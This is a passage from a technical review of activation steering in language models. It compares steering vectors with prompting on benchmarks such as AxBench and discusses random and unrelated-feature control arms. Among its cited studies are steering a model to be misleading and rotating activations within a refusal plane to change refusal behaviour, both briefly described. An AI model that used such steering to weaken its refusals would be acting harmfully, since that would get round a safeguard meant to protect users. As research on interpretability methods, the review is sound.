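| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 13.4 | 85.7 | 91.5 | +3.8 |

On Phi-3-mini and the smaller Gemma, the vectors had no effect by themselves, so an experiment with only steered and unsteered arms would have missed their benefit. When combined with a request in the prompt, they added 6.4 and 7.4 points over the request alone. This may be partly because five of the twelve instruction types have details to fill in, such as how many sections to write. One fixed vector can't specify the number, but it might make the model more likely to act on a number in the request.

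The gain came with a loss of coherence on every model, from half a point on the larger Gemma to about four points on Mistral. The combined arm also does not show that the *direction* of the vector mattered. Testing this would require another arm with the same request and a random vector of the same size.

### When the model ignores the request

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a tool called Auto Steer that turns a short description such as "be funny" into a steering intervention. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them and chooses an activity level for each feature. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared Auto Steer with prompting on 14 behaviours, including being humorous, concise, empathetic and misleading.

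The experiment used 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, with three from each of its 57 subjects. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an answer, and GPT-4o-mini scored that text from 1 to 5 for behaviour and coherence. With 14 behaviours, this gave 2,394 answers per arm for each model.

| | Unsteered | Prompt-only | Auto Steer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
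| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.25% | 46.28% | 52.9% |
| Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.88% | 73.42% | 79.0% |
| Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting did, but accuracy was 20 points lower on the small model and 13 points lower on the large one. Some behaviours reduced accuracy far more than others. Steering the small model to be educational and accessible lowered its accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so some of the loss comes from text too garbled to contain a final choice.

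The paper concludes that prompting gave the best overall balance. But the request hardly changed the behaviour, which suggests a problem with the comparison. It raised the average behaviour score by only 0.20 on the small model and 0.02 on the large one. Unsteered answers scored only about 1 for humour, emotion, empathy and motivation. If the request had raised those four scores to 4 and left the other ten unchanged, the average would have risen by about 0.86. A model with 70 billion parameters can write a joke when asked, so probably either the request was poorly worded or the exam format overrode it. The paper includes the judge's prompts but not the wording of the request.

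A request that fails like this distorts the comparison in both directions. It makes steering look better at producing the behaviour, because steering is compared with a weak prompt. It also makes prompting look less harmful to accuracy than it may be. If a request to be funny has no effect, the model will answer chemistry questions as well as before, but a request that did produce jokes might reduce accuracy too.

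The comparison with the unsteered arm doesn't have this problem. Auto Steer at its default strength lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the small model and 12 on the large one. Sprejer and colleagues tried only that strength, and they acknowledge that a weaker setting might keep more accuracy.

The combined arm had inconsistent effects on behaviour. The interaction was +0.32 on the small model and −0.26 on the large one, where the combination did worse than Auto Steer alone. On both models, adding the request recovered about six points of the lost accuracy. The same failed request could have weakened the combined arm, so the results don't rule out a stronger combination.

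### Control and quality in summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found a similar trade-off in a more natural writing task. They steered thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The targets were a topic, positive or negative sentiment, simple or complex language, and toxicity. For the prompt-only arm, they added a phrase to the basic summarising instruction, such as a request for simple language, but included no sample summaries. They varied the steering strength in both directions, and scored most outputs with automatic measures instead of an LLM judge.

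On news articles, the smallest Llama (1 billion parameters) wrote summaries with an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for a positive summary raised this to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Steering therefore changed sentiment more than prompting did only at a strength of 2, where the writing can also start to deteriorate. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. In a separate check by an LLM judge, apparently with the vector for simple language, steering lowered fluency from 0.98 to 0.93 at a strength of 1 and to 0.45 at a strength of 2. Sentiment steering reduced quality less than some other vectors did, so its fluency may have held up better.

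Strong steering also made the model invent facts that suited the target sentiment. One article reported criticism of the airline Finnair for wrongly claiming that it didn't fly over Ukraine. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the small Llama wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers. That summary would score well on a sentiment classifier, so a comparison with prompting also needs to measure faithfulness to the source.

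Steering didn't outperform prompting for every target, even on this small model. A request for complex language raised the estimated US school grade of the summaries from 12.6 to 15.2, while steering reached at most 14.3. Prompting also improved more than steering with model size, and the two were on par on larger models. Requests for a topic or for toxic language had little effect on the 1-billion-parameter Llama but worked on the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions. A model that follows instructions poorly is therefore a bad choice for testing whether steering beats prompting on larger models.

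Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control and, at moderate strengths, the best balance between control and text quality. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the combined arm shifted sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At equal strengths the combination damaged the text more than steering alone did, so its advantage comes from working at a lower strength. A team that reuses the best steering-only strength in its combined arm could miss this advantage.

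Those numbers still don't isolate the vector's contribution, because Braun and colleagues used a neutral prompt at zero strength and an encouraging one at every positive strength. The first step up from zero therefore includes the full effect of changing the prompt. The gain from the vector is the difference between the combined arm and a prompt-only arm with the same wording. Their toxicity results are clearer evidence that steering and prompting work together. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, moderate steering produced a large increase in toxicity only when the prompt also asked for toxic language.

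### Targets that suit a vector and targets that suit a request

Whether steering or prompting scores higher can depend on the choice of target. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports average scores on Llama 3.1 8B of 90.8 for steering and 87.9 for prompting on personality traits, but 51.4 for steering and 89.1 for prompting on imitating public figures. The paper's explanation is that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but struggles to supply the knowledge needed to sound like a particular person.

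Xu and colleagues found an even larger gap when the target required exact wording, such as the phrase "self-authored" to express autonomy. On Gemma, a plain request scored 3.17 out of 4 for these personality targets, while the mean-difference vector scored 0.05. A constant push at every token seems well suited to qualities that run through a whole text, like mood or tone, but badly suited to making a specific phrase appear once.

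Prompting also has weaknesses. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting answers in a box, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-answer formatting, probably because a request works less well when it conflicts with the model's usual format. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that prompting remained strongest on AxBench, but that a new steering method beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models tested. A paper that covers only one kind of target can therefore find that steering beats prompting, or the reverse, depending on which kind it covers.

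### Is prompting a fair rival?

Developers train chat models extensively to follow instructions, but nobody trains them to respond well to a vector added at layer 12. *On representation steering* (2025), a Stanford NLP blog post by Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of AxBench, describes the models as "heavily post-trained" to follow instructions. On this view, comparing steering with prompting mostly measures how much work went into instruction following, so we learn little about steering when it loses.

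Whether that objection succeeds depends on what the paper claims. If it claims that steering is a useful way to control a chat model, the prompt-only arm is essential. Users get the benefit of instruction training whether or not they steer, and they have no reason to give it up to make the comparison fair. Using a model without instruction training would remove prompting's advantage, but few users want to know how the two methods compare on such a model.

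The advantage is also less one-sided than it sounds, because many vectors depend on instruction training themselves. Subbiah and colleagues made theirs from answers the models gave when told to adopt a style. Heyman and Vandeputte went further and treated a prompt as a form of steering. They ran the same answer through the model with and without the request and subtracted the activations:

Δᵢ = aᵢ(with request) − aᵢ(without request)

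where aᵢ is the activation vector at token i of the answer. The size of Δᵢ varied greatly, with a strong push at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector applies the same push everywhere. Training interventions to imitate the uneven pattern worked much better than a mean-difference vector, and in some tests better than the prompt. So one reason simple vectors lose to prompting is that they are a cruder intervention, which is a fair thing for a comparison to reveal.

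The objection does hold when the claim is about what a direction represents. A vector could steer the model much less effectively than the prompt "please be honest" and still be the direction the model uses for honesty, so that claim needs other controls, such as random directions and unrelated features.

Prompting can also fail because users can override or dilute an instruction with their own text, as Stanford NLP's post notes. The post also reports that a trained steering method for suppressing concepts resisted attacks that defeated prompts. That resistance is a good practical reason to steer, but to demonstrate it, an experiment has to test both arms against the same attacks, since ordinary questions would not reveal the difference.

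### What a steering prompt costs

Another defence of steering is that it's cheaper. A request takes up space in the key-value cache, and the model attends to it each time it writes a token. Stanford NLP gives the memory for a request of x tokens as

M = x · (d_k + d_v) · L

where d_k and d_v are the lengths of the stored keys and values and L is the number of layers. The rest of the text occupies memory at the same rate, so the request's share of the cache is just its length divided by the total length. In a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token request takes about 2.5%. A steering vector takes about 0.02% on the post's assumptions for a model with 7 billion parameters.

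The vector uses about a hundredth of the memory that the request does, but this saves only around 2.5% of the cache, and the saving shrinks as conversations get longer, to about 0.6% at 16,384 tokens. The extra computation is well under 1% at either length.

In the post's summary, prompting has an overhead below 0.06% for requests of 50 to 400 tokens in contexts longer than about 4,000 tokens, but the post's formula gives a memory overhead of 1.2% to almost 10% at that length. A long request with several examples therefore adds noticeable overhead in short conversations, and the best-performing wording may also be the longest. If thousands of users share the same request, a server can often store its keys and values once and reuse them, which removes much of this overhead.

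Steering requires work that the formula leaves out. Someone has to collect examples, choose a layer and strength, and run the model on software that allows the intervention, which rules out most models available only through a company's servers. A paper that argues for steering on grounds of efficiency should report the length of the request that steering replaces and the typical conversation length, because a 2.5% saving in memory won't justify much loss of accuracy.

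## Benchmark baselines and what AxBench found

Most of the studies above used their own targets, prompts and judges, so their scores are hard to compare. A benchmark fixes those choices, so anyone can test a new steering method against the same baselines. Several later papers use AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025, for this purpose. In its best-known result, prompting beat the steering vectors by a wide margin, and SAE features did badly even compared with the other steering vectors.

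### Concepts, training examples and strengths

AxBench covers the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma 2 9B, at layers 20 and 31. For each of these four settings, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's lists of SAE feature labels, most of which are machine-written. The concepts include "references to rental services and associated equipment", C++ syntax, and "statements about the nature and condition of entities".

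Each concept in AxBench has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them, working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. The Gemma model itself wrote the other half without a concept to include, and different concepts share these answers to save money. The two halves differ in author, content and often genre, since the concept-free half mixes prose, code and mathematics. A mean-difference vector could pick up some of GPT-4o-mini's style along with the concept.

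Several of the methods steer by adding α times a unit vector at the chosen layer, and differ only in which vector they add. Difference-in-means uses the ordinary mean-difference vector. The SAE method uses the decoder direction of the feature whose label supplied the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a vector both to make the model more likely to write the positive examples and to detect the concept in text.

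Wu and colleagues set the steering strength α by multiplying the direction's largest activation on a set of texts by a factor. If the largest activation is 50, a factor of 0.4 gives α = 20. They tried 14 factors between 0.2 and 5.

Each concept is tested on ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday requests to chat models. The steered model answers each instruction at all 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. Answers to five of the instructions are used to choose the strength for that concept, and answers to the other five at that strength are used to compute the score. Each steering method produces 70,000 answers per setting, of which 2,500 count toward its score.

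AxBench's prompting baseline has no steering strength to tune. Its prompts are better than the one-line prompts in many steering papers because GPT-4o-mini writes one for each concept and can include examples.

### How the judge's grades become a score

GPT-4o-mini also grades the answers. It gives 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for whether the answer is on the topic of the instruction, and for fluency, using a separate prompt for each. Wu and colleagues found that with a single combined prompt the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. The score for an answer is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

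score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

where c, i and f are the concept, instruction and fluency grades, and any zero makes the whole score 0. Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little below their ordinary average of 1.67. Grades of 2, 2 and 0 have an ordinary average of 1.33 but score 0, so a method gets no credit for fluent, relevant answers that lack the concept.

In one published example, the concept was positive sentiment and the instruction was to explain natural selection. The prompted model wrote a cheerful but accurate explanation that scored 1.5 overall, with grades of 1 for concept and 2 for the rest. Steered with the SAE feature, the same model opened with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described it as an event with enthusiastic participants.

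An answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since no score falls between 0 and 1, an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the answers scored zero on one or more criteria. Small averages in the table below therefore reflect frequent complete failures more than weak effects.

### The results with and without prompting

Wu and colleagues use LoRA and LoReFT as finetuning baselines. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, while LoReFT trains small edits to its activations.

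| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

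The best vector reaches only 61% of the prompted score, but without the prompting baseline in the top row, these results would look like a success for steering. LoReFT, which counts as steering here because it changes activations while the model runs, would come first, ahead of LoRA. ReFT-r1, a single vector at a single layer, comes close to LoRA. A paper that compared only vectors could accurately report that the new one, ReFT-r1, scored more than twice as high as difference-in-means and more than three times as high as an SAE feature.

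The two models differ greatly in ways the averages don't show. On Gemma 2 2B, LoReFT and prompting are nearly tied at about 0.71, and ReFT-r1 isn't far behind at layer 10. On the 9B model, prompting rises to 1.07, LoReFT gains only a little, and ReFT-r1 falls slightly on average. A team that tested only the smaller model could reasonably have called trained steering competitive with prompting. The larger model seems better at following the request but no easier to steer with a vector.

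Wu and colleagues also counted how often each method beat the SAE feature on the same concept, counting a tie as half a win. Prompting won 94.5% of the time, ReFT-r1 81.8% and difference-in-means 58.7%. These figures come from the paper's table of win rates and match the averages of the table's columns. The paper's text instead gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference-in-means. Those numbers may be left over from an earlier draft, so the table is the safer source to quote.

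A direction can also be good at detecting a concept but bad at producing it. AxBench tests detection separately, by measuring how often a direction ranks a text with the concept above a text without it. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, did this about 94% of the time, nearly matching the best method. But its direction scored only 0.098 for steering, below the SAE features. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing each labelled SAE feature with the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples. Detection improved greatly, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

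### The arms that AxBench leaves out

The steering table does not include a random direction as a control, so it ranks methods without testing whether their effects are specific to the directions they use. This is less worrying for ReFT-r1 than it would be in a study of refusal, because a random direction could plausibly make a model refuse but is unlikely to make it bring up rental equipment. The probe's direction also works as a rough control, since Wu and colleagues added it in the same way and chose its strength by the same rule, and it scored less than a fifth as much as ReFT-r1. The SAE features scored only slightly higher than the probe, so the missing control matters a good deal for them.

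AxBench also has no unsteered baseline, because its smallest steering factor is 0.2. An unsteered model can score above zero, since some concepts are so broad that ordinary answers include them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* includes this baseline for 50 AxBench concepts, and the unsteered models scored between 0.15 and 0.17. If the unsteered Gemma models had scored about the same in the original benchmark, the SAE features' score of 0.165 would be almost no improvement.

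I don't put much weight on that comparison, because the later paper used a different judge and longer answers. Its difference-in-means vector also scored 0.48 on Gemma 2 9B, well above either figure in AxBench, so its version of the test may be easier to score well on. Including an unsteered row in the original table would have settled the question with very little extra work.

### Did AxBench choose the wrong strengths for SAEs?

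Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal in May 2026, arguing that AxBench's evaluation was unfair to SAEs. Among other criticisms, they say that Wu and colleagues used a single steering strength α for every feature, although different features probably need different strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen chose α separately for each feature.

AxBench's text contradicts this. Wu and colleagues write that they selected the best factor for each method "independently for every concept", using the five instructions set aside for the purpose. An appendix plots how often each factor came out best for each method, which would make no sense if they had used one factor for all 500 concepts. Even a constant factor would have given different values of α, because the largest activation differs between features.

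The misunderstanding may come from another appendix. When Wu and colleagues tuned settings such as learning rates on ten concepts, they did use one constant factor, and they acknowledge that this may have led them to underestimate steering performance. But that tuning was for methods that needed training, so it can't explain the low scores of the SAEs, which were already trained. Both teams have released code, so readers can check the selection step there.

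Jørgensen and Hansen's results also suggest that steering strength wasn't the main problem. They ran 100 random SAE features with the original Neuronpedia labels through their own evaluation, apparently with a separate strength for each feature, and the scores were similar to those in AxBench. Their better results came from features they had selected and labelled themselves.

### Better features and easier labels

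Jørgensen and Hansen labelled SAE features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, discarded rare tags, along with features that looked unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered Gemma 2 9B by clamping these features at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the average AxBench score was about the same as LoRA's, though prompting still scored higher.

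The steering score is level with LoRA's and much higher than 0.165, but the LoRA score comes from AxBench, which used much vaguer labels. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new labels and its score improved too, which they suggest is because the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might well have improved for the same reason. The like-for-like comparison in their paper is therefore between steering and prompting, and prompting scored higher, despite the title's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

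When Jørgensen and Hansen restored the original Neuronpedia labels of their selected features, the features still steered better than random ones, so easier labels don't fully explain their advantage. On the concept grade alone, the selected features scored nearly as well as prompting. Most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and relevance, which fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as "*controlled* damage".

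Selecting features by detection worked here, though it had failed in AxBench. An important difference is that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, including concepts that no feature matched well, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag without a good match. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is good evidence that *some* SAE features steer well and do roughly what their labels describe. It is less helpful to someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept, because the SAE may have no good feature for it.

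### Two newer methods against prompting

Heyman and Vandeputte train interventions to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, and they report that their method beats prompting on two of AxBench's four settings. Their best version intervenes at every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. The scores below all come from their comparison, which also includes HyperSteer, an earlier method in which a second network generates the intervention from a written request.

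| Method | Acts at | 2B, layer-20 concepts | 9B, layer-20 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference-in-means | One layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | One layer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate prompting | One layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| HyperSteer | Generated for each request | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Token-by-token pushes trained to imitate prompting | Every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

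On the smaller model, the method scores substantially higher overall than prompting because the concept appears more strongly, but its answers are noticeably less relevant. Someone who wants a helpful answer with a hint of the concept might still prefer the prompt.

On the larger model, 9B, the lead is only 0.045. With 2,500 scored answers per average, chance alone could shift the difference by up to about 0.055 in either direction, even if all the answers were independent. Heyman and Vandeputte also took the prompting scores from AxBench instead of rerunning the prompts, and their winning method was the best of eight variants. I'd call this result a tie. That is still a big change from the original table, in which the best vector scored little more than half as high as prompting in the same setting.

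The constant vector's result is perhaps more surprising, because it uses the same formula as difference-in-means at the same layer but scores 0.903 instead of 0.322 on the 9B model. So AxBench's low scores for simple vectors were due partly to how people built vectors at the time, and less to a limit on what adding a vector can do. The same training worked much less well on the 2B model, where ReFT-r1 stayed ahead.

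*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, from October 2026, keeps the constant vector and tries to clean it, without any gradient training. It measures the target concept's average activation μₜ from μ_G, the average over all the concepts, instead of from concept-free text. It then removes the parts of the difference that look like background variation:

v = P(μₜ − μ_G)

The matrix P keeps only a small number of directions, often 32, and discards everything else. To find them, the method computes how widely each concept's activations spread around μ_G in every direction, and records this in a matrix S for each concept. It then takes the leading eigenvectors of

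A = Sₜ − r · (average S of the other concepts)

These are the directions along which the target concept's activations vary widely and other concepts' activations don't. The number r controls how heavily the method penalises variation that other concepts share.

In a test with ten AxBench concepts, the experimenters skewed the training examples so that about 90% came from one unrelated topic. Without the projection P, the vector pointed largely towards that topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the similarity was 0.07 and the score was 0.543. AxBench's ordinary training data is also skewed, because different models wrote its two halves, and that may be one reason plain difference-in-means does so poorly on it.

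The paper compared the cleaned vector with prompting on AxBench and three other tests. TruthfulQA uses questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score combines the percentages of truthful and informative answers. The others measure the expression of personality traits and emotions. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Arm | AxBench (0–2) | TruthfulQA (0–100) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
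|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Cleaned vector | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The cleaned vector does worse than prompting only on AxBench, and the same was true for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. But plain difference-in-means also does better than the prompt on the other three tests here, so the reversal has more to do with the tests and the prompt than with the new method.

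The prompt looks particularly weak on TruthfulQA, where the model scored lower with it than without it. The experimenters tuned the vector's settings for each concept, but for prompting they used one short instruction, roughly asking the model to focus on a concept throughout its response. A better-worded request for truthful and informative answers might have closed part of the gap. On Qwen3, the personality scores were 86.3 for the vector and 85.8 for the prompt, so a slightly better prompt could have reversed the order.

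### What the shared test settles

AxBench let Heyman and Vandeputte compare their method with prompting, LoRA and HyperSteer without rebuilding any of them, because the concepts, training examples, instructions and grading prompts were already the same. This only works when later teams keep those parts unchanged. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* also reports "AxBench" scores, but it uses a tenth as many concepts, Qwen2.5 32B as the judge and answers of up to 300 tokens. Its scores are suitable for comparing the experimental arms within that paper, but they shouldn't be compared with the original AxBench scores.

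Prompting's score in the original benchmark does not seem to depend on GPT-4o-mini both writing the requests and grading the answers, which could have led it to reward text that resembled its own writing about the concept. In the later paper, the requests followed a fixed template and a different model graded the answers, and prompting still scored 1.03 on Gemma 2 9B, close to the original 1.07.

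There is less evidence from human judges. In the same paper, 23 people graded 296 answers from four steering methods and the unsteered model, and their grades ranked the five in the same order as the automatic judge's. Prompting wasn't one of the methods graded, so this doesn't check AxBench's main result. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that clearly matched the label but still got a concept grade of 0. In a trial with students, they saw no clear sign that the judge favoured particular methods, though they caution that the sample was small.

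The concept labels are a more serious limitation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings, and that this partly explains the poor SAE scores. A wrong label hurts the SAE method more than the others. ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means learn from examples of whatever the label describes, while the SAE feature is fixed in advance and the judge gives it a lower score if its label is wrong. The SAEs for the 2B model were also at a disadvantage because they were trained on the version of Gemma without chat training and then applied to the chat version.

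Both models date from 2024, and neither is large. Prompting improved sharply between 2B and 9B parameters, so its lead over simple steering vectors may be wider on current models. But two sizes of one model family aren't enough to establish a trend. The concepts are mostly topics and kinds of text, which are easy to request in a prompt, so the ranking may not hold for targets like sycophancy or refusal.

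AxBench also tests only one short answer at a time. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* extended the test to 20-turn conversations on Qwen3 8B, using five AxBench concepts, and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept. Between the start and end of the conversations, that share fell from 93% to 80% with the cleaned vector and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. With plain difference-in-means, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself.

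## Random directions and unrelated features as control arms

AxBench has no random-direction arm, although drawing a random direction takes only a few lines of code. An unrelated-feature arm takes more work, because the experimenter has to choose suitable features, but it is usually a stricter test of the steering vector.

### Drawing the random vectors

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw one number for each entry of the activation vector from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Call the result g.
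2. Rescale g to the length of the real steering vector v: r = ‖v‖ · g / ‖g‖.
3. Run the experiment with r in place of v, keeping the layer, token positions, strength, prompts, decoding and judge the same.
4. Repeat with new draws, recording the seed for each one.

Drawing a random vector's entries independently from a standard Gaussian makes every direction equally likely. Saving the vectors as well as the seeds is safer, because another software version may produce different numbers from the same seed.

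When an intervention combines several vectors, a random control should match the size of the total change to the activations, not just the strength α. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3 1.7B with three SAE features at once, each of length 1. The sum of the three vectors had length 1.91, so a strength of 500 moved the activations by about 955. For the control, they used random vectors of length 1 at a strength of 1,000, because a strength of 500 would have moved the activations only about half as far.

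Clamping a feature pushes the activation by a different amount at each token, c − f(h), where c is the clamped value and f(h) is the feature's original value. A matched control applies the same amount at each token along a random direction. A constant push of the same average size would disturb some tokens more than clamping did and others less.

### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular to the real one

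On a flat sheet of paper, a random arrow often points partly along any other arrow. With thousands of dimensions this almost never happens. The squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and all d entries follow the same distribution, so each squared entry averages 1/d. Choosing the axes so that the first one lies along v makes the first entry equal to the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. That cosine averages zero, and its typical size is

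1/√d

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries per activation vector, so the typical cosine between a random direction and the real steering vector is 1/64, or about 0.016. Roughly 95% of random directions are between 88 and 92 degrees from the real vector. A random vector therefore contains almost none of the target concept, so the experimenter doesn't need to remove the concept from it first.

A random vector can still disrupt the model even if it is nearly perpendicular to v. Vu and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Angular Steering* that models such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale the activations to a standard size before each attention step and feed-forward network. If a random vector is as long as the activation it is added to, the sum is 1.41 times as long as the original. After rescaling, the original content therefore reaches the next step at 71% of its usual size, mixed with an equal amount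 of noise. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment, the added vector was longer than the activation, and the original content was reduced to about 64% of its usual size.

Random directions are a very weak control for interventions that remove or rotate part of an activation, because so little of the activation lies along any one of them. Removing a random direction from a 4,096-dimensional activation typically changes it by only 1.6% of its length. Vu and Nguyen steer by rotating activations within a plane that they build from refusal directions. As a control, they rotated activations within a random plane, which had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

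A random plane captures only about 2% of the length of a 4,096-entry activation, so even a half-turn within it moves the activation by at most about 4% of its length at each intervention point. The refusal plane should capture far more, since the activations for harmful and harmless requests separate along it. The result is some evidence that the choice of plane matters, but the random arm matched the rotation angle and not the size of the change. A stricter control would use planes that capture as much of the activation as the refusal plane does.

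### Why unrelated features are harder to beat

A random vector spreads its length evenly over all dimensions, including many along which real activations hardly vary and to which later layers may barely respond. Later layers are more likely to respond to an autoencoder's features, because the autoencoder learned those features to reconstruct real activations.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a large difference between steering with a feature and steering in random directions on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model for a soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. While it answered, they steered it away from a feature for encyclopaedic talk about AI capabilities, or by the same amount in a random direction. Steering away from the feature cut the variety of words to 27% of its unsteered level, and an automatic check for broken text flagged 12.5% of the answers.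 With five random directions, variety stayed at 90% and the check flagged nothing. The difference was smaller when they steered *towards* the feature, which left variety at 79%, compared with 94% for random directions.

That feature has nothing to do with soup or tyres, yet steering with it disturbed the answers much more than random vectors of the same length did. A steering vector could therefore have a larger effect than every random direction just because it's learned. To attribute that effect to the labelled concept, the experimenter also has to compare the vector with learned directions for other concepts.

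The control directions have to meet several conditions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose unrelated features that ranked in the top 1.4% of the dictionary for activity on the everyday prompts but had little connection with the target vocabulary. They also grouped the features in threes whose sums were about as long as the original sum. A control arm with features that are almost never active, or with a shorter sum, would be easier to beat.

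A mean-difference vector doesn't come from a dictionary of features, so the closest equivalent to an unrelated feature is a vector built by the same procedure from examples of a different contrast. Experimenters can make the test even stricter by shuffling the original pairs or by using controls that change the output distribution by a similar amount.

### How many controls are enough

With several controls, the experimenter can rank the real vector among them. If the real vector is no more special than the controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which gives a p-value:

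p = (1 + number of controls at least as strong) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of controls, and "strong" refers to the size of the measured effect. The 1 in the numerator counts the real vector. Without it, a vector with a stronger effect than all five of its controls would get p = 0, a level of certainty that five draws can't justify. If an effect in either direction would count as a success, the ranking should use absolute values.

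| Number of controls (B) | p if no control matches the vector | p if one control does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

With a single random vector, p can't fall below 0.5, however much larger the real vector's effect is. Twenty random vectors are just enough to meet the conventional 5% threshold, but only if the real vector beats all of them. Fifty or 99 are a better choice when runs take little compute, because p can then stay below 5% even if one unusually strong random vector beats the real one.

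More prompts don't make up for too few directions. A thousand prompts can measure one random vector's effect very precisely, but not how much the effect varies between random vectors. An interval calculated from those thousand outputs will look narrow because it leaves out this variation. Any paper with a random arm should therefore report the number of directions separately from the number of outputs, and ideally the result for each direction.

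The ranking also assumes that the real vector got no special treatment. If a team picks the layer and strength that work best for the real vector and then runs the controls at those settings, the real vector has an unfair advantage.

### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

In Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, that advantage was not enough for several of the vectors. Three models that read medical images answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a chest X-ray showed pneumonia. The test set had 390 images with pneumonia and 234 without. For each model, Farina and colleagues built three vectors:

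- a pneumonia-text vector from 30 statements that described pneumonia and 30 that didn't
- an image vector from 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 30 normal ones, all with the same question
- an answer-bias vector from 30 affirmative and 30 negative phrasings with no medical content

For each vector, they used separate images to pick the best of 45 combinations of layer and strength, then ran 20 random vectors at that setting.

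The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct) with sensitivity (the share of pneumonia cases the model finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

At a fixed decision threshold of 0.5, the pneumonia-text vector raised the F1 of one model, MedGemma, from 0.576 to 0.868. The answer-bias vector raised it slightly more, to 0.873. The unsteered model probably answered "Yes" too rarely. A model that answered "Yes" for every image in this test set would have a precision of 0.625, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of 0.769, so a push towards "Yes" can produce a large gain without any medical knowledge.

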